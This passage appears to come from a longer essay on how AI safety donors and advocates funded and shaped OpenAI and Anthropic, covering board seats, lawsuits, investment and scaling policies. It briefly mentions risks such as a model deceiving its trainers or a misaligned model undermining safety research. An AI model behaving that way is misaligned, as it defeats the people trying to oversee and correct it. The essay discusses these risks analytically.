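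The Future of Life Institute tried cooperation. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded this charity in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. In January 2015 it held a closed conference in Puerto Rico, where people who worried about superintelligence met leading AI researchers, including Hassabis. An open letter then called for research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk promised the institute $10 million to pay for it. That summer the institute gave about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams, mostly at universities. Musk's gift is easier to count as a gain than most in this history, because it paid for safety research and did little to make AI more capable.

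### The emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015, four months after Musk's pledge, Altman emailed him to say he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Tech Emails, an online archive of executives' correspondence, lists the message among the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial that made much of this history public.

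By 24 June the plan was for the lab to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the donor behind Open Philanthropy, so the idea included a link to effective altruist money from the first weeks. Altman had also been preparing a public letter on regulation, which he now proposed to hold back until the lab was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

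Musk had therefore agreed to the creation of a competitor to DeepMind seven weeks before he attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, which makes his attendance look worse.

Altman's email is three sentences of argument, and most of the premises are unstated. Written out, they are something like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not any particular group tries.
2. How it turns out depends heavily on who builds it first.
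3. A nonprofit under Altman, Musk and their colleagues would be a better first builder than Google.
4. The nonprofit has a real chance of winning, and its entry will not add so much danger that it cancels the gain.

Altman was very likely right that nobody could have prevented AGI for ever, but that doesn't mean nobody could have delayed it. Even five more years would have been valuable to anyone who thought the control problem unsolved. Few groups would have had to slow down. When Open Philanthropy looked in 2017 for leading organisations that were openly working towards AI powerful enough to change the world, it found only DeepMind and OpenAI, with a secretive start-up called Vicarious as a possible third. Before OpenAI existed, DeepMind was the only clear case. But Google, Facebook and Baidu were all spending heavily on neural networks by 2015, and one of them would presumably have aimed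 at AGI within a few years.

Who builds advanced AI first matters a great deal if the danger is that one company or one man gains too much power. If the danger is that nobody can control the machine, a charity's machine is as deadly as Google's unless the charity takes more care. Altman's stated reason was about power. He wanted "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and OpenAI announced that it would share its research widely. In January 2016, when the lab was three weeks old, an acquaintance sent Musk an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this idea. Alexander's argument was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and the last steps come quickly, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told his colleagues that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building advanced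 AI. He thought sharing was the right strategy for the moment, at least for "recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

The founders had offered only their own assurances that OpenAI would be better than Google, and within two years some of them had stopped believing it. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who ran the lab day to day, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and told him that the company he was proposing would let him become a dictator himself. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later with an email that began, "Guys, I've had enough."

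A little arithmetic helps with the last premise. Let *w* be the newcomer's chance of winning, and *a* the amount by which its victory would raise the chance of a good outcome. Let *c* be the amount by which the extra competition lowers that chance, whoever wins. Entering the race helps only if

*w* × *a* > *c*.

A lab that has a one-in-five chance of winning, and would be ten percentage points safer than Google, therefore does net harm if it adds more than two points of racing risk. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that a lab that cannot compete but keeps publishing may make things worse, because Google can copy its advances at once. That December Musk put the chance that OpenAI would matter beside Google at 0% without a dramatic change. If he was right, *w* was zero, and any racing risk the lab added was net harm.

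He was wrong about that, as became clear when ChatGPT came out in 2022. But OpenAI raised *w* by taking on investors and products, which made it more like Google and so reduced *a*. Competition began immediately. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his whole staff, and a day later OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

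### What became of the billion dollars

The first plan was to raise $100 million. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes Musk's objection that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI announced the billion on 11 December 2015. Its listed donors included Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and Peter Thiel, who had already backed Yudkowsky's institute and then DeepMind.

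OpenAI received only a small part of the $1 billion it had announced. According to Tech Emails, Altman asked Musk in February 2016 whether he could give $20 million a year for three years. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million in all. OpenAI has said that while it was purely a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, which is roughly $130 million in total, or 13% of the announced amount.

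OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he provided 70% of the cash while the famous people named on the website gave nothing. Musk grants that "dustin donated", meaning Moskovitz, but adds that Moskovitz never showed up. By OpenAI's figures, the other donors eventually gave at least twice as much as Musk, so the 70% can describe only the early period.

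Even so, Musk gave the lab nearly four times what he had pledged to safety research in January 2015, and he made both gifts out of the same fear.

### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

Moskovitz's money reached OpenAI through Open Philanthropy, and that grant is the best-documented case of safety funders paying for an AI lab. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant publicly that March. The foundation gave $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed this arrangement instead.

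The foundation said openly that the money was secondary. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable, and the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to argue for studying the policy problems ahead and for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The foundation thought that safety researchers would increasingly need to work inside leading labs, and that a leading lab's interest would make the subject respectable. It also argued that if world-changing AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any group that worked only on risk. Legg had earlier made essentially the same argument to Yudkowsky.

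The page also has a short section on personal relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Elsewhere on the page, the foundation explains that it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, so at least two of the advisers it relied on in this field worked for the grantee. Few people would now dispute that judgement, since those were the two labs to watch in 2017. The ties are more troubling for what came afterwards, because Karnofsky's job was to supervise his housemates' employer.

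The blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman) objected to the grant within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). Some people thought a board seat for 3% of a billion-dollar endowment was a bargain. Hoffman argued that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a donor looking at the field a year later would see OpenAI on the list of safety grantees and conclude that the experts approved of it.

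Several readers disagreed with Hoffman in the comments. One asked for any evidence that OpenAI, with famous founders and all the talent it wanted, needed legitimacy from a foundation. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a lot to it. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be expanding an organisation whose mission, in his view, increased the risk.

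Documents that came out later support both his critics and him. The grant was 3% of the billion but as much as 23% of what OpenAI actually raised as a charity, so the money mattered. The endorsement mattered too. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," and it helped most with hiring. Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year when OpenAI's founding staff were on $275,000 plus some YC stock. No one can say how much of OpenAI's moral standing came from Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI had attracted its first staff long before the grant. But a lab that recruits on its good intentions gains something when the main funder of AI safety joins its board.

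Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, other things being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that the grant was a separate question, since much of its purpose was to gain a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

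He was right to separate the two. OpenAI was already 15 months old and would have gone on without Open Philanthropy. Defenders of the grant say that without it OpenAI would most likely have looked for commercial investors sooner, so the money may even have slowed it down a little. That is possible, but research money also pays for experiments, and a lab with more good results raises its next round more easily. Either way, the value of the grant depends on what Karnofsky could do with the board seat.

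### What the seat could and could not do

The pressure on the board came from the price of computers. In a post contesting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 message in which Sutskever listed what the lab needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI". The list included the best AI results every year, more than eight times as many graphics chips, growth in staff from 55 to 200, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Each item would make AI more capable and none was safety research, but if safety depended on beating rivals, anything that helped the lab win counted as work on safety. All of it cost money, and Sutskever thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware.

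Musk and the others agreed that summer that they needed a for-profit company, but not on who would run it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan that would have given Musk a majority stake and the right to fill four of 12 board seats, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have filled one each. Musk told the jury that he had expected new investors to dilute his share quickly. The talks collapsed after the "Honest Thoughts" email, and Musk wrote that he would give no more money until the others firmly committed to stay. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the terms he set for that commitment. Musk left the board in February 2018.

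The exhibits contain one account of Karnofsky using his position. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Altman had just told her Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit. Altman said Karnofsky might give a good deal more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, though he had not committed himself, and mentioned $100 million. This is hearsay at two removes, and Altman was then telling Musk how much he liked the nonprofit. If it is accurate, Karnofsky tried to do what the grant was for. The sum was still only about a hundredth of what OpenAI's founders thought they would need.

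In March 2019 OpenAI set up the for-profit arm after all. Altman's draft announcement promised that the nonprofit's board would control the company and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A safety-minded director would ask for rules like the cap and the voting restriction, and Karnofsky may have helped shape them, but there is no public record that he did. According to a secondhand account, his presence led to good changes that confidentiality agreements keep private. OpenAI had strong safety researchers in these years, but Amodei and Christiano were on its staff before he joined the board.

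Karnofsky was now one of eight directors, and the company was about to take $1 billion from Microsoft. His foundation's three-year grant was ending. As a director, he could still ask questions, see plans early and, with enough votes from other directors, dismiss the chief executive, but he could no longer offer or withhold enough money to matter to OpenAI. He left the board in 2021, after his wife and several of her colleagues had left to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

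### November 2023

The board used its strongest power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Sutskever, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. There is little evidence that the dismissal was a coup by the safety movement, though many people thought it was, and Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. The four did not cite any particular danger, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, rather than concerns about product safety.

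Altman was out for five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell at a very high price. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the trial confirmed that OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic that week. OpenAI had promised in 2019 to join forces with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race. The companies did not merge. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

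Musk told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. In 2023, the employees' threat to leave decided the dispute over Altman's dismissal, and Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss him, signed their letter. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but they had no way to keep the staff, and Microsoft owned the computers. OpenAI's founders had designed the board to overrule people with a financial interest in the company, and by then nearly everyone who worked there had one.

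The influence that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2017 was gone within seven years. The four directors acted suddenly and explained themselves badly, and a more patient board might have kept Altman out or kept its seats. But it would have faced the same staff and the same dependence on Microsoft, and it is hard to see how a single early grant could have protected it from either.

### Musk v. Altman

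Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had filed too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

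The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. Musk said he would appeal. DW reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact and there was plenty of evidence for the jury's answer.

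The exhibits allow some judgement on the merits, though both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers emphasised Brockman's note that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried only about accepting Musk's conditions and then going back on them, and that he never accepted them. The note reads more broadly than that. But Musk's own actions weaken his defence of the nonprofit. In September 2017 he registered a for-profit company to take OpenAI's work forward, and he later wanted to make the lab part of Tesla. None of the four men treated the charity as a safeguard worth keeping if that meant falling behind Google.

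Altman told the court that he and his co-founders had never wanted AGI under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". Anthony Aguirre, who now leads the Future of Life Institute, criticised everyone involved, telling Axios that the motive was power and asking whether anybody still believed that love of humanity was part of it. His institute had started its research programme with Musk's $10 million. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Musk signed it and started xAI the same month to compete with OpenAI.

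## Anthropic: a competitor founded and funded in the name of safety

Before Musk founded xAI, other people who had helped build OpenAI had already set up a company to compete with it. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020, and several colleagues soon followed. In 2021, seven of those who had left, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

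The AI safety movement had provided DeepMind with an introduction and OpenAI with a grant and a director. Anthropic's founders, many of its early staff and nearly all of its first $700 million came from the movement.

### Why they left OpenAI

Amodei had overseen GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, so his reason for leaving was not an objection to building large models. The founders have usually described the split as a disagreement about safety. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book on OpenAI, agrees but adds that the split was also about power. By her account, Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting colleagues who disagreed believe they still had a say. Amodei was among those who took their worries about Altman to individual directors.

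Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board to oversee safety. If the staff who cared most about safety found it easier to leave than to change OpenAI from inside, his seat had not helped them much.

They were also in a hurry. Several of them had shown that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Each new generation would therefore cost far more than the last, and in a few years a new company might not be able to afford to catch up. "We're on a clock," one of those who left told Hao. They started Anthropic when they did because of these rising costs, not because of any discovery about how to make AI safe.

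### The case for another lab

The founders had two main arguments for adding a competitor to a race they considered dangerous. The first, set out in a March 2023 essay on the company's "core views", was that safety researchers have to work where very capable models exist. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its trainers, may appear only in such models. Some remedies need them too, because a method that relies on one AI to criticise another's answers doesn't work if the critic isn't capable enough. Training these models costs so much that a safety lab needs investors and eventually customers.

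This argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Back then, hardly anyone outside a few companies could look inside a model like GPT-3, but researchers can now download much better ones. Safety researchers could also have done the work at OpenAI or DeepMind, although the founders could fairly reply that they had tried. It is less clear how close to the frontier a safety lab has to stay. A model a year behind the best would have many of the same problems and put less pressure on everyone else.

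Amodei calls the second argument a "race to the top". If a lab that takes precautions also sells an excellent product, its rivals' customers and employees will ask why those companies don't take the same precautions, and legislators can require by law the precautions that one firm has shown to be practical. Amodei told Time magazine that he wanted to make it possible for every company in the industry to be good, rather than for Anthropic to be the only good one.

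The inequality for OpenAI's entry into the race, *w* × *a* > *c*, leaves this benefit out. There *w* was the newcomer's chance of winning, *a* the benefit if it won and *c* the harm from extra competition. Let *b* be the amount by which the newcomer's example raises the chance of a good outcome if somebody else wins. Entry then helps if

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* > *c*.

Suppose Anthropic had a one in five chance of finishing first and would be ten percentage points safer than the others. On average, that would be worth two points. If its example made its rivals two and a half points safer, that would be worth another two. A lab that will probably lose can therefore still justify itself by its effect on the winner. But *b* and *c* tend to rise together, because rivals pay attention to a lab that takes their customers and also hurry to win them back.

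### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The round raised nearly as much as OpenAI had raised in all its years purely as a charity.

Most of the second round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who said he was making money to give it away. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that mutual acquaintances put him in touch with Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and that both men worried about powerful AI. Late in 2021 Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his exchange, FTX, for non-voting shares amounting to 13.5% of Anthropic. The investment valued the company at about $3.7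 billion before it had a product. Anthropic announced the round in April 2022 at $580 million, of which FTX had supplied about 86%.

FTX collapsed that November with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts. Bankman-Fried had been using their money illegally, and he is now serving 25 years for fraud. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares for a total of about $1.34 billion to repay customers. The buyers included the Ford Foundation, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job. Just before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, Grigera Naón valued the stake at more than $35 billion.

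Of all the steps in Anthropic's rise, Bankman-Fried's investment probably depended most on the safety network. Few other investors in 2021 would have paid half a billion dollars for a non-voting minority stake in a company with no product. Anthropic finished training its first version of Claude within months of getting the money. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and soon afterwards Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic. Amodei's team would surely have attracted a technology company by then even without Bankman-Fried's money, so Anthropic would probably still have existed, though smaller and perhaps a year behind.

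### Amazon, Google and the stock market

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and another $4 billion in November 2024. Venture capital firms followed with billions more. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus by a blogger who writes about AI risk. The two rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were about 0.5% of that total.

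On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest until then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, reports that Amazon's and Google's stakes were then worth about $316 billion together, more than twice what the seven founders held.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In an amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic put all its future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

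Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold shares without votes, and the founders jointly control 50.1% of the ordinary vote through one special share. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

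DeepMind's founders never got anything this strong from Google. But an investor can have influence without votes, and a company that has promised to spend $895 billion has to keep growing to pay for it. In a 2025 staff memo obtained by a journalist, about taking money from the Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged part of the problem, writing that investors who might fund later rounds gain "soft power". His solution was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, and to refuse if the investors asked for any.

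### Staying behind the frontier

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, but kept it for safety research and began to release it only after other companies' public models had nearly caught up. Anthropic gave up the chance to release its chatbot first, which is good evidence that the founders meant what they said.

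A month after the essay, the news site TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch to new investors. The company wanted to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Some people in AI safety, who had learned of the plan from a journalist, felt misled, though the pitch did not strictly contradict the essay because a lab can train a model without releasing it.

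The releases soon became more ambitious. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic reported, and that October Anthropic became the first large lab to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself. After the Claude 3 launch, the writer Gwern Branwen recalled coming away from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei thinking that Anthropic would train the most advanced models for research but release only second-best ones. Others had the same impression. Anthropic seems never to have promised this, so nobody can hold the company to it, even if some of its early supporters relied on it.

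By 2026 Anthropic no longer presented itself as a company that stays behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the same prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the company's admission that Claude does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

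### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main attempt to start a race to the top was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic borrowed the policy's graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 covered the models of the day, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Each level required its own security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

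Competitors adopted similar policies, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. It is hard to say how much Anthropic influenced them, because the British government had asked leading labs to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British officials, so they may have helped prompt that request.

Safety advocates disagreed about the policy. Paul Christiano, who had recently become an Anthropic trustee, thought it made a pause more likely because it set definite conditions for one. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that an enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk further. Siméon Campos, a risk management specialist, considered the policy a weak version of methods that other industries already use. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the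 name, which implies that there is a responsible way to scale.

Anthropic loosened the policy as its models approached the limits. In 2023 it had promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards but without a public definition of Level 4. When a reporter asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company did at least apply the Level 3 safeguards before it had established that the model needed them.

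The third version, in February 2026, made bigger changes. Anthropic had promised to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, and it withdrew that promise. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while others raced ahead.

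The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors, though Kaplan may be right that a pause by one lab would achieve little. If each lab will stop only when the others do, the least careful lab determines when any of them stops. A race to the top needs a company willing to go first even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and by 2026 Anthropic considered the disadvantage of pausing alone too great.

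### "Moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued in a 2025 essay that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He calls the essay a countercase and "not a balanced analysis", and he leaves out good things he thinks Anthropic's staff have done.

He begins with the founders' work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. He says they then started a company that promised safety while competing on capabilities, and took safety donors' money before turning to investors who wanted growth. He criticises Anthropic for seeking weaker rules in California and working with military contractors, and thinks it prefers to campaign about dangers that are distant or cheap to fix. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not reassure him, because its choices for the board include Jay Kreps, who built a data company, and Reed Hastings of Netflix,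 both of whom Anthropic praised for their experience of making companies grow.

Ellen also describes a cycle that has happened three times. Founders express their fears about AI, and safety-minded donors and engineers join them. The company comes to depend on a technology giant for money and computers. Its early supporters lose faith in its leaders and back the next founder who promises to do better. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all fit this description reasonably well, although Anthropic has stayed more independent than DeepMind did.

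He is most persuasive about Anthropic's promises. Its 2023 policy did get weaker, and the company, which had said it did not wish to advance capabilities, now sells some of the most capable models in the world. He is less persuasive about how much its early products sped up AI development, since he concedes that none of its releases up to late 2024 was a major advance on what others had. He grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but says it is still reckless. Whether that is a fair standard depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Being less reckless matters much more if its staff and money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI than if they would have gone into stopping the race.

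Anthropic generally answers such criticism by saying that stopping is not a real option. In an essay of November 2026, Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Although he thinks AI can be made safe, he has also put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

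Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, explains that people who agree about the facts still disagree about the company because they differ on how hard the AI safety problem is. Anthropic is doing much of what one would want if the problem is difficult but careful people can solve it with good operations. But if the problem is much harder, even the most careful lab in the race may be far from careful enough.

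### Judges who own shares

Many of the people who know most about AI safety are not independent judges of Anthropic, because they work there, own part of it or hope for money from somebody who does. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, calculates that employees' shares and options were worth close to $250 billion at the offering price. The company had about 5,300 employees, and one outside estimate is that 600 early employees each had holdings worth more than $100 million.

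All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth about $114 billion on Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not said how much would go to AI safety. Even a small part of the money would transform the AI safety field, given that Open Philanthropy gave away roughly $4 billion for all causes in its first decade.

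That prospect alarms people for different reasons. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that a movement he distrusts has become very rich. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the stock market launch, Williams (2026) worries that the movement has grown too close to the companies to restrain them.

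A conflict of interest does not require anyone to be dishonest. If Anthropic's shareholders became the main donors to AI safety, they would naturally support groups that test Claude, improve its alignment or refine the company's policies. A group that thinks Anthropic should shut down would find it harder to get a grant, even if nobody decided to exclude it. After some years, most of the field's paid researchers would work on projects that take Anthropic's existence for granted, and a new recruit might think that was all AI safety involved.

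People as well as money have moved to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in January 2025. That November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character. At Open Philanthropy he had led the team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. These moves are sensible for anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for existing, but they leave fewer experienced people outside the company to question those reasons. Amodei now denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days. The donors who backed him have a financial interest in Anthropic regardless of his denial.

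The staff's wealth also matters for control of the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's employees forced their board to take Altman back in 2023. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees would have a formal role, with far more money at stake.

Shareholders can still speak out or leave. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to the danger rose sharply over the next few days, as the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown.

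Shareholders also have more reason to oppose a pause by Anthropic alone than a slowdown across the industry. If Anthropic stopped alone, competitors would take its customers and its shares would fall, whereas it would keep its place and lose much less if a law slowed every lab. One would therefore expect people with a stake in the company to favour limits on the whole industry and to doubt the value of stopping alone. Anthropic has held roughly that position since February 2026. The position may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to check the argument for themselves.

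### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei later echoed its name in two essays on slowing AI development, "We Must Pace the Frontier" and a sequel. A list of signatories saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 entries on 28 July, some of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, about a tenth of the company's staff. OpenAI had 330 and Google 191, though Google is a much larger company. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and other Anthropic founders, as well as Carlsmith and Coxon.

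This is some of the best evidence for the race to the top. A call to slow down is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who build the models, and nearly half of those who signed came from Anthropic. Its founders could hardly have organised such support from a university or a charity. But the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so concern extended well beyond the company that safety donors had funded. It is difficult to tell whether that concern spread from Anthropic or grew as the models became more alarming.

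The company has also made some sacrifices on its own. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost federal business as a result. On 30 November, eleven days after the stock market launch, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. He presented the news as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

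*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of Amodei's statement. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Amodei wrote that no accident or security breach had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

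A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will slow down without the whole industry, at least for that long. The founders' voting majority may have helped, because new shareholders could not have removed them for the delay. Anthropic also had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and could afford to wait.

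In his essay, Amodei asks for laws that would require much more than Anthropic has done voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of improving AI. In October, Anthropic had told investors that its business depended on progress towards that full automation. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to everyone, since Anthropic would then lose nothing to its rivals by obeying it.

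In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, and that the world needs many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He would have the American labs start again only if China is determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

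## Safety research that also made models more capable

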